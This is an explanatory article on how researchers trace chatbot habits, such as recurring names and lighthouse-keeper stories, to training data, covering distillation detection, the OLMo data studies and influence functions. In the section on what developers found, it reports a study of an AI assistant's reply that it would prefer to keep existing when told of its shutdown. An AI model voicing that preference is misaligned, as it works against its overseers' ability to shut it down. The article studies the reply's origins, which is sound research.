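Others have looked for the names' origins in existing text. Brzozowski and Chung describe a blog post by Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 descriptions of science-fiction books. The journalist Max Read traced Elara Voss to two video-game characters, Lilian Voss and Elara Dorne. Both explanations rest on resemblance, and neither shows that the developer trained on those texts or that removing them would change the name. The surname's presence in book descriptions also doesn't explain why Gemini uses "Aris".

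The names are now spreading across the web. On Zenodo, an open repository for research, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers from journals that don't exist. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the researchers searched by journal title, not by her name. One paper on ResearchGate, a network for academics, lists Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as authors. A future model from any company could learn the names from such pages.

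### Why different makers' models share a trait

Some invented characters, including Elias the lighthouse keeper, appear in the outputs of models from several makers. A shared source is one explanation for a shared trait, but there are others, and each requires a different comparison to test.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The makers used the same corpus | Similar base models trained on different known corpora | Only models trained on that corpus show the trait |
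| One model trained on another's outputs | Versions from before and after the other model's release | The trait appears only afterwards, along with the other model's unrelated quirks |
| Both models learned from chatbot text on the web | Base models with web data from before and after late 2022 | The trait becomes more common with newer data, at many makers |
| The makers used similar post-training | A base model and the chatbot made from it | Only the chatbot shows the trait |
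| The models are more capable | Models of different sizes trained on the same data | Only the larger models show the trait |

If a chatbot shows a trait that its base version lacks, the cause could still be either its maker's own preferences or another chatbot's answers, which developers often use in post-training. The investigator would then need to check whether the trait appeared only after the other chatbot's release. Outsiders can't run most of these comparisons on closed models, whose makers rarely offer the base version, so they have to use models with downloadable weights instead.

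Comparing model versions can correctly identify when a habit began but suggest the wrong cause. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to other modes during training. An outsider who noticed the date might have guessed instead that OpenAI had added fantasy novels to the training data.

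Comparing settings of the same model was more useful. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in all other responses. Outsiders could have found a gap that large by switching personalities on the chat page, but OpenAI needed its own training records to identify the reward signal as the cause.

### Detecting training on another model's outputs

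Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can transfer quirks as well as skills. Brzozowski and Chung describe earlier work in which the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in the outputs of models fine-tuned on five unrelated subjects. Claude had written the training texts, and at the time it usually gave that name to experts it invented.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, test for distillation with a reference model, in this case an earlier version of the suspected student. They collect answers from several possible teachers and score each teacher's answers:

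score = loss under the earlier version − loss under the suspected student

For example, suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 0.90 under the earlier version and 0.60 under the student, while teacher B's have losses of 0.55 and 0.50. A's score, the drop in loss, is 0.30, and B's is only 0.05. A is therefore the likelier teacher, although comparing losses under the student alone would point to B.

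To check the method, the researchers distilled small models from three known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The score ranked the right teacher first among four candidates for all 19, whereas ordinary loss failed for every student of two of the teachers. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first. The score also ranked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, first among ten candidates for all seven publicly released models known to have trained on its outputs.

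That accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning. This seriously limits the method's use on closed models, which often hide their reasoning or show only a summary.

It is also harder to decide whether distillation happened at all, because some candidate always ranks first. Rawat and colleagues require the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold. They set this threshold using other models, which in the DeepSeek-R1 test were other students of DeepSeek-R1. The method then detected distillation in six of the seven models and raised no false alarms when the researchers removed DeepSeek-R1 from the candidates. The threshold worked less well for teachers that the researchers had not used to set it. In the controlled experiments, when they removed the real teacher from the candidates, the method wrongly named another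 teacher for 5 of 19 students.

Rawat and colleagues then applied the score to models whose history is disputed:

- **QwQ-32B**, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fits DeepSeek-R1's answers best when compared with its own preview version. The preview came out in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, so the dates fit too.
- **DeepSeek-R1** itself fits the answers of OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. It also assigns relatively high probability to the unusual characters that o1 tends to use, but the comparison relies on a much older DeepSeek model, so other changes in training could contribute.
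- **GPT-OSS**, OpenAI's downloadable model, has no suitable earlier version. The researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and consider the result highly uncertain.

These results are leads for further investigation. They are most persuasive for QwQ-32B, where the earlier version is close in date and design. The method doesn't account for the possibility that the candidates could have trained on one another's outputs or that the student could have had several teachers. OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, employs one of the researchers and helped fund the study.

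The method needs log-probabilities for text the investigator supplies, so it mainly suits student models with downloadable weights. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' replies. The investigator trains one substitute model to imitate the suspected teacher and another to imitate the student, then compares which internal components the substitutes use. The test was correct every time, but the only teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and the students were all versions of one small model.

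Developers can also mark their model's outputs so that they can later detect distillation. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adjust the teacher's choice of words to leave a pattern that a student is especially likely to pick up in training. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests another detector on students built from 24 different model designs. When the students learned from less random outputs, which made detection harder, the detector flagged every student under one watermark setting and about half under another, at a significance threshold of 0.01. Only the teacher's developer can mark its outputs, so a journalist who suspects distillation would need that company's help to use the test.

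## A worked case: why chatbots write about Elias the lighthouse keeper

Comparing models can show that several share a habit, but finding its source requires searching training data. In the case of Elias the lighthouse keeper, researchers had both the comparison and the data, because one of the models that wrote about him was OLMo, whose training data is public.

### From an odd coincidence to a measurement

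In *Meet Elias Thorne, top 50 oncology author*, the software engineer Daniel May describes asking Gemini twice for "a story in 10 sentences". Both times it wrote the same story, which began with an old lighthouse keeper called Elias polishing a brass railing. He then gave the prompt to eight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Grok. Four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, and two of those named him Elias. May also found that Google searches for "Elias Thorne" were flat until late 2025 and peaked in early 2026. He found books under that name for sale on Amazon, including a handbook of alternative cancer treatments.

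A test of eight models can suggest a pattern but is too small to measure it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model. They gave each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. This cost $180, and any outsider with a paid account could repeat it.

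They used another model to pick out the first names, settings and occupations in each story, and kept the words that at least half of the models used. A statistical procedure that looks for sharp drops in a ranked list then reduced these to 11 core words: Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor, conductor and lighthouse. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

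People rarely write such stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted the same words in 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum. Their counts imply that at most 1.4% of those stories contain any of the 11 words, although the stories are on average about as long as the chatbots'.

The abstract describes "little difference between models", but that is misleading for the names. These are the rates per million words:

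| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

All four models overuse lighthouses and keepers. Even GPT, which had the lowest rate, used "lighthouse" about 240 times as often as contemporary novelists do. The name Elias, however, appears mostly in Gemini's output, and Claude hardly used any of the three names. The study left out surnames, so it has no figures for "Elias Thorne".

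### Searching OLMo's training data

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the core words in texts a model could have learned them from. They started with CONLIT, a collection of 2,700 English-language books published between 2007 and 2021, and then searched the data Ai2 had published for OLMo 3. OLMo 3's pre-training data contains about 3.89 billion documents, most of them written by people.

They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to separate fiction from other texts. In a test with equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, about a quarter of the passages it labelled fiction were not. The error is probably larger on web text, where fiction is scarcer, and the misplaced non-fiction would make "Elias" look rarer in fiction than it is. But this error can't explain the result. Even if only one in ten of the selected pre-training texts were really fiction, and "Elias"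 appeared only in those, its rate in them would be about 40 per million words, far below the 893 in OLMo's own stories.

| Word | Published books | Fiction in pre-training data | Stories in post-training data | Stories OLMo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

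The three names are much more common in the post-training stories than in books or web fiction. They also rank in the same order there as in OLMo's output, with Elara first and Mara last. This is consistent with OLMo having picked them up in post-training, though three names would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

Hamilton and Mimno report that about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, or 3.8%, include a core word. They also counted separately for the stages of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning.

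| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The stages add up to 3,010 stories, slightly fewer than the total they give, but the difference is too small to matter.

### Why the counts do not explain the habit

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of these words in the training data cannot explain how often models use them. For example, "mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, yet OLMo wrote "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor".

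This argument has a gap, however. Training examples that answer a similar request affect a model's response to "Write a story" more than fan fiction about a named cartoon character does. Suppose that only 500 of the 78,958 stories answered a bare request, and that 250 of those featured a lighthouse. Lighthouses would then appear in 0.3% of all the stories but in half of the relevant ones, and frequency could explain the habit after all. Hamilton and Mimno's counts don't separate the stories by the request that prompted them. They note that more complex prompts produced similar behaviour, which makes this explanation less likely, but they give no figures. The data is public, so anyone could check how often lighthouses appear in the stories that answer bare requests.

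Their count for preference training also includes only the accepted answers. Each example pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one, and what the model learns depends on the difference between the two. If lighthouses appear in 8% of both, training should do little to favour them, but if they appear in 8% of accepted answers and 1% of rejected ones, it may push the model towards them.

### The guess about alignment training

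Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model's behaviour acceptable, may have taught OLMo to avoid copyrighted characters and sex. Stories about lighthouse keepers would then have been among the safest examples left. When they sorted the post-training stories by topic, they found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, along with crude humour and adult content, none of which OLMo normally writes. They leave this explanation to future work.

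A small bias in training can grow into a conspicuous habit, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. But avoiding unsafe stories doesn't explain why a model would write about lighthouses in particular. About 96% of the post-training stories contain none of the core words, and many of those must be harmless too.

Other studies of OLMo support the idea that post-training narrows a model's stories, but they don't show why. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning after each stage. Averaged over 15 tasks, the reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. A version that skipped the first two stages was about as varied as the base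 model in creative writing.

This weakens any explanation that relies mainly on preference data, since most of the narrowing came earlier, in the stage where core words were rarest. Such an explanation could still be right, because supervised fine-tuning could have made the stories more alike and preference training could then have shifted them towards lighthouses. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model also wrote less varied continuations of *New Yorker* stories as post-training went on, though they point out that their design cannot identify which data or rewards were responsible.

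### The WildChat story

Newspapers and websites gave the public a simpler account. Much of it goes back to an email from Hamilton to the technology site 404 Media. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) quotes the email. He described today's models as a family tree with GPT-3.5 at its root, because developers used its conversations to make WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. He said that 166 of these exchanges contain the name "Elias" and are in the familiar lighthouse style. In his account, models trained on WildChat copied the style, then passed it on when developers used them to write new training data.

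The paper doesn't contain the figure of 166 or evidence for this chain of transmission. Hamilton and Mimno had expected to find most of the core words in WildChat and datasets derived from it, which supplied 59,266 of OLMo's post-training stories. Only 1,803 of those stories, or about 3% (a table in the paper gives 2.6%), contained a core word. That is below the average for all post-training stories. WildChat-derived data supplied more than half of the stories with core words, but only because it supplied about three-quarters of all the stories.

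The 166 conversations are also a very small share of the fiction in WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that over a third involved fiction, with users drawn especially to fan fiction and erotica. At most, about one in a thousand of those fiction conversations contains the name, and users may have chosen it themselves in some of them.

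It is also unclear who wrote the lighthouse stories that OLMo learned from. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the supervised fine-tuning answers for the reasoning version came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A story listed as WildChat-derived could therefore be DeepSeek-R1's reply to a request that someone once typed into ChatGPT, in which case the lighthouse came from DeepSeek-R1. This would fit Hamilton's family tree if DeepSeek-R1 had picked up the motif from GPT-3.5's writing, but nobody has shown that it did.

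Several press accounts went further than the evidence:

- **WildChat as a cause:** Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (2026) reported that the researchers attributed the habit to datasets widely used by AI companies, with WildChat as a possible example.
- **Alignment as the answer:** Prada (2026), in *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne*, presented the guess about alignment training as the researchers' explanation, without mentioning that they hadn't tested it.
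- **Two-thirds of stories:** Both articles put Elias the lighthouse keeper in about two-thirds of the stories. The real figure, 66.6%, is the share containing "lighthouse", "Elias" or "keeper". Elias can't be in two-thirds of the stories if his name appears in only 26.5%.
- **A loop through the web:** IFLScience suggested that chatbots learn the story from earlier chatbot stories posted online. That could affect future models, but the core words were rare in OLMo 3's web data, so it is a poor explanation for OLMo.

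The most careful account came from Fingerlakes1.com, a local news site in New York State. Its article *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) gave the two-thirds figure correctly and noted that the paper does not show that WildChat alone caused the pattern.

### From OLMo to the closed models

Hamilton and Mimno measured the habit in four models but could search the training data of only one, OLMo. Their evidence that core words are rare in published books applies to all four models, but their findings about pre-training and post-training data come only from OLMo.

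The pre-training result probably also holds for the closed models. They almost certainly learned from much of the same web text, and a word would have to be hundreds of times more common in their data to match its rate in their stories.

The post-training result is much harder to extend to other companies' models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would need to have used the same stories as Ai2, or others with the same bias, and their training would need to have magnified it in a similar way. Hamilton and Mimno's abstract calls it "likely" that all current models used the preference data in which they found the core words, but the paper gives no evidence for this. As with the invented experts, the names suggest a cause specific to each company. Mara, the name GPT uses most, is the rarest of the three in OLMo's post-training stories, and Claude's stories are full of lighthouses but almost never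 include an Elias. The shared lighthouses could also have come from training one model on another's outputs, or from similar rewards.

### The experiment that would settle it

For OLMo, researchers could find out whether the 3,053 stories caused the habit by training the model without them:

1. Start from Ai2's published base model and repeat the original post-training several times. This checks that the habit comes back and shows how much it varies by chance.
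2. Repeat the post-training without the 3,053 stories. In preference training, remove both answers in each affected pair.
3. In a further set of runs, remove the same number of other stories from each stage, in case the loss of any 3,053 stories has an effect.
4. Give every model the five original prompts 1,000 times each, and count the core words.

If lighthouses became rare only in the output of the models from step 2, the removed stories would have caused the habit. If they stayed common, the cause would be something else, perhaps stories about harbours and beacons that a search for 11 words had missed.

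The model might also replace the lighthouse with another stock setting, such as a windmill. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of 44,782 stories from 20 models, reports a similar effect with names. Banning a list of overused names merely made other names more common, and stories written without a detailed prompt remained alike even when the names varied. If OLMo switched to windmills, the 3,053 stories would explain why it writes about lighthouses but not why it keeps writing the same kind of story.

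Testing the guess about alignment would require a different training run that keeps the lighthouse stories but removes the examples that teach OLMo to avoid adult or copyrighted material. If the guess is right, lighthouses should become less common as other kinds of story return.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either experiment. Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of OLMo that Ai2 had already trained, and the study of character names changed how models choose names while writing, without retraining them. A simpler test needs no new training, because Ai2 has released the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after each stage of post-training. Anyone with suitable hardware could ask each version for a few thousand stories and see at which stage the lighthouses appear.

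## How researchers with full access attribute outputs to training data

Training OLMo again without the lighthouse stories would be a retraining test, the most direct way to measure influence. For a single document, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data and record how probable it makes the output in question.
2. Remove the document and train a second model, with the same starting weights, the same settings and the remaining data in the same order.
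3. Record how probable the second model makes the same output, and compare:

removal effect of z = f(θ without z) − f(θ)

Here z is the document, θ is the full set of model weights, and f is whatever the researcher measures, usually the log-probability of the output. Suppose the prompt is "The clock on Marnby's corn exchange has run" and a model gives the continuation "four minutes slow since 1887" a log-probability of −2. If that falls to −7 when the model is trained without the history society's page, the page made the phrase about 150 times as likely.

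Nobody can retrain a model once for every document in a large corpus. OLMo 2's training data contains 3.2 billion documents, so this would take 3.2 billion extra training runs. Testing only ten suspected documents would still take ten times as much compute as training the original model, and probably more, because chance differences between runs can hide a small effect unless researchers repeat each run.

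Removing one document at a time can also give a misleading answer if other copies remain, as with the 300 tourism sites. Researchers therefore have to identify related documents beforehand and remove them together.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the result of a retraining test from the original model alone. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

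Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all N documents as small as possible. If the average loss is pictured as the height of a bowl, the trained weights lie at the bottom, where the ground is level. Removing a document changes the bowl's shape slightly. The old weights are then on a gentle slope, and the new lowest point is a short distance away. An influence function estimates how far away it is and what moving there would do to the output. The calculation uses three quantities:

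- The training gradient, g, gives the slope of the document's own loss. It contains one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
- The Hessian, H, gives the curvature of the bowl, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In a steep part of the bowl, a small move reaches level ground. In a shallow part, it takes a longer one.
- The query gradient, q, contains the rate at which f, the measured output, rises as each weight increases.

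The formula follows in three steps:

1. Before the removal, the slopes of all the documents cancel out. Document z contributed g/N to the total, so removing it leaves a slope of −g/N.
2. Moving the weights by a small amount Δθ changes the slope by about HΔθ. The ground is level again when HΔθ = g/N, so Δθ = H⁻¹g/N. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature.
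3. Multiplying each weight's movement by its entry in the query gradient, and adding up the results, gives the change in the output:

f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g

A document therefore has a large influence on an output if removing it from the training data would change weights that the output depends on, even if the two share no words.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a tiny model has two weights. Weight a is its estimate of how many minutes slow church clocks run, and b is its estimate for corn exchange clocks. The model is trained on ten pages. Eight describe church clocks that are 2 minutes slow on average, including one that is 3 minutes slow. The other two describe corn exchange clocks that are 2 and 4 minutes slow. If the loss on each page is half the squared error, training sets a to 2 and b to 3.

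The query is the combined error of a town with one clock of each kind, so f = a + b = 5 minutes. Raising either weight by 1 raises f by 1, so the query gradient is (1, 1).

The loss on each page has a curvature of 1 in the weight that page concerns. Eight of the ten pages concern a, so the average curvature is 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. The two weights don't affect each other here, so inverting the Hessian means taking 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a and 1/0.2 = 5 for b.

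| | Church clock, 3 minutes slow | Corn exchange clock, 4 minutes slow |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Multiplied by the inverse Hessian | (−1.25, 0) | (0, −5) |
| Estimated change in f if removed | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Actual change after retraining | −0.143 | −1 |

Both clocks are one minute slower than the model's estimate, so their gradients are the same size. The corn exchange page has four times the estimated influence because the model estimates b from only two pages and a from eight.

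The estimate is close for the church page but only half the true value for the corn exchange page. The formula assumes that removing a page barely changes the shape of the bowl, but removing one of only two corn exchange pages changes it a lot. The estimate may therefore be least accurate for obscure facts that appear in only a few documents, and investigators often want to trace such facts.

### What the approximations drop

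The Hessian for a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the formula to Anthropic research models of that size. Most later work on large models relies on similar shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What it drops |
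|---|---|
| Treat each layer of the network separately | Curvature that links weights in different layers |
| Build each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices | Many interactions between weights within a layer |
| Score only the layers that process each token by itself | Influence through the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens |
| Use only the final weights | The course of training, including when the model processed each document |
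| Rank a sample of the pre-training data | Every other document, and all post-training examples |

The formula can also fail because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no downward curvature and add a small constant, called damping, to its curvature. The formula then works, but instead of the result of retraining, it estimates how the model would respond to a change in a document's importance if a penalty kept the model's weights and outputs close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this more limited response because full retraining was too expensive.

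Even with these shortcuts, researchers have to compute a training gradient for every candidate document. Computing them for a whole pre-training corpus would cost about as much as pre-training, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat the computation for every query. They reduced the cost by processing dozens of queries together. For some queries they instead used word matching to choose 10,000 candidates, but this can miss documents that are related to the output in meaning but share few of its words.

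Developers can also compute the gradients once and store compressed copies. Li, Le and colleagues did this in *LoRIF* (2026) for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and a model with 70 billion parameters. That many examples is realistic for a post-training dataset, but OLMo 2's training data contains about a thousand times as many documents.

### What developers found

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant, told it was about to be shut down, said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects, including Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer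 seems lonely and asks the crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

A great many texts seem to have contributed to the replies, each with a small effect, so it would be wrong to conclude that the assistant got its reply from the science-fiction scene. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. In the eight queries for which the researchers plotted scores, no text scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

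The researchers also found that a text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A page that read "Four minutes slow since 1887: the clock on Marnby's corn exchange" might therefore do little to help a model complete a sentence that starts by mentioning the clock.

These results concern the pre-training of models smaller than the one that wrote the assistant's replies. They can suggest how such a reply became possible, but not why post-training made the assistant choose it.

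In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. They then searched the top 500 documents, or 0.01% of the sample, for the correct answer.

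They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These figures may understate how well influence functions find supporting documents, because the sample held only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data and may have contained no document with the answer to some questions. The researchers also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, so its lower percentage does not show that influence functions work worse on larger models.

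Some of the influential documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese. A search for the English phrase would have missed them, as it would miss the German diary about Marnby's clock.

For the mathematical questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Many of the documents showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, they included code and textbook explanations for calculating slopes. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. This suggests that the models had learned a method, which is another reason to distrust word-for-word matches in a model's mathematical working.

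### Checking influence scores against known sources

The top 500 documents in such a ranking may look relevant without having caused anything. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where they had evidence of which sentences the model had learned from. The study, from November 2026, proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
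2. Train one model on all the sentences and another without the separated ones.
3. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. The separated sentences are the likely reason for the difference.
4. Rank the training sentences by influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten come from the separated group.

The models used GPT-2's design, and the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, which should remove most of the influence unrelated to the pattern.

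| What the separated sentences contain | Example | Top ten results that contain it, with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | Up to 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | Which girls ran? | At most 51% |
| Words that normally need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | At most 35% |
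| Facts, in Wikipedia | The same | At most 26% |

The 86% is harder to interpret because, when the researchers removed the separated sentences from the larger models' training data, accuracy fell to chance or below for every grammatical pattern except this one. They suspect their filter missed some of the relevant sentences.

Many of the other top-ten results were still related to the grammar. For "The boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "The boy hurt his knee". A model could plausibly learn from such a sentence that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns.

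Facts were harder to attribute to training data. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the openly licensed corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

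These are net changes. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. But the filtered model also got roughly 160 facts right that the full model had got wrong, so the overall fall was much smaller. The researchers suggest that removing a wrong answer can help with other questions. A model that has never learned about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably played a part too, since they trained each model only once and used a different data order for each.

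Even so, the filtered Wikipedia model got about 60% of the facts that the full model got right. The filter may have missed some sentences that used other names for the same entities. The test also offered a fixed list of possible answers, so a model could sometimes pick the right one because it was the most familiar name on the list.

This makes the low score for facts hard to interpret. In the top ten results for the Wikipedia model, 19% of sentences mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. The influence function may have failed to find the sentences that taught the fact, or the model may have relied on sentences that mention Warsaw without Poland, in which case the ranking was partly right. The choice of questions favours the first explanation, because the filtered model had got all of them wrong. But the method clearly erred in ranking fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October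 23." highly, because the scoring gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text. Such fragments made up about 22% of the top sentences.

The test was also easier than a real investigation. The researchers knew the right answer and could subtract the influence on a wrong answer. Without that subtraction, the results for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore" were poor. They also searched only 5 million sentences and made sure the ones about each fact were among them.

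Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of approximating the Hessian. K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and TrackStar was slightly ahead on facts. Ignoring curvature gave the worst results.

### Whether the scores predict what happens

An influence ranking can contain relevant documents and still be a poor guide to the effect of removing them. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a document, changing its weight in training and changing the overall data mix are separate interventions, so an estimate for one may not hold for another. They describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the data reduced it by 33% but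 made the model considerably worse at predicting text.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, had more success with grammar. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and looked for sentences that influenced how the models handled a grammatical pattern but didn't contain the pattern. For each of 15 patterns, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences of this kind and retrained the model. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The drop was larger for every pattern in all five of the models they started from.

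For the five patterns that appeared in enough sentences to compare, removing 60,000 influential sentences without the pattern did more damage than removing 60,000 that contained it. Searching for examples of a habit can therefore miss much of the text that supports it. But these models trained on every sentence 40 times, and the removals covered 2.5% of the corpus, so the experiment doesn't show that influence scores can predict the effect of removing one web page from the training data of a model that processed it once.

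Predictions of a single example's effect vary widely in quality. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related family of methods that follow the model through its training steps. They left one example out of one step, completed the training, and measured how the result changed. They compared these measured effects with the predicted ones using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

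The usual formulas assume a simpler training procedure than developers now use. When Deng and colleagues corrected the formulas for this, the correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Predictions were worst when each training step changed the weights a lot. The corrected method needs a record of the training run, which only the developer normally has. Leaving an example out of a single step is also a smaller change than never training on it.

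Attribution is especially hard for text that the model knows well. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, its top 50 included only about 45% of the right documents. TRAK, another common method, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

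The explanation lies partly in the training gradient. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

If the model assigns 99% probability to "1887" on the history page, that factor is 0.01. The word that carries the fact then adds very little to the page's score, and the many other words outweigh it. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest token scores in each document, which raised the share of correct documents that the methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Nobody has shown that these changes work as well for facts that a large model learned in pre-training.

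Attributing behaviour to fine-tuning data has had mixed results. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues used influence scores to find training examples expected to make four models more or less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the models' behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores found examples that could change the behaviour if rewritten, but did not reliably predict the effect of the examples as they stood.

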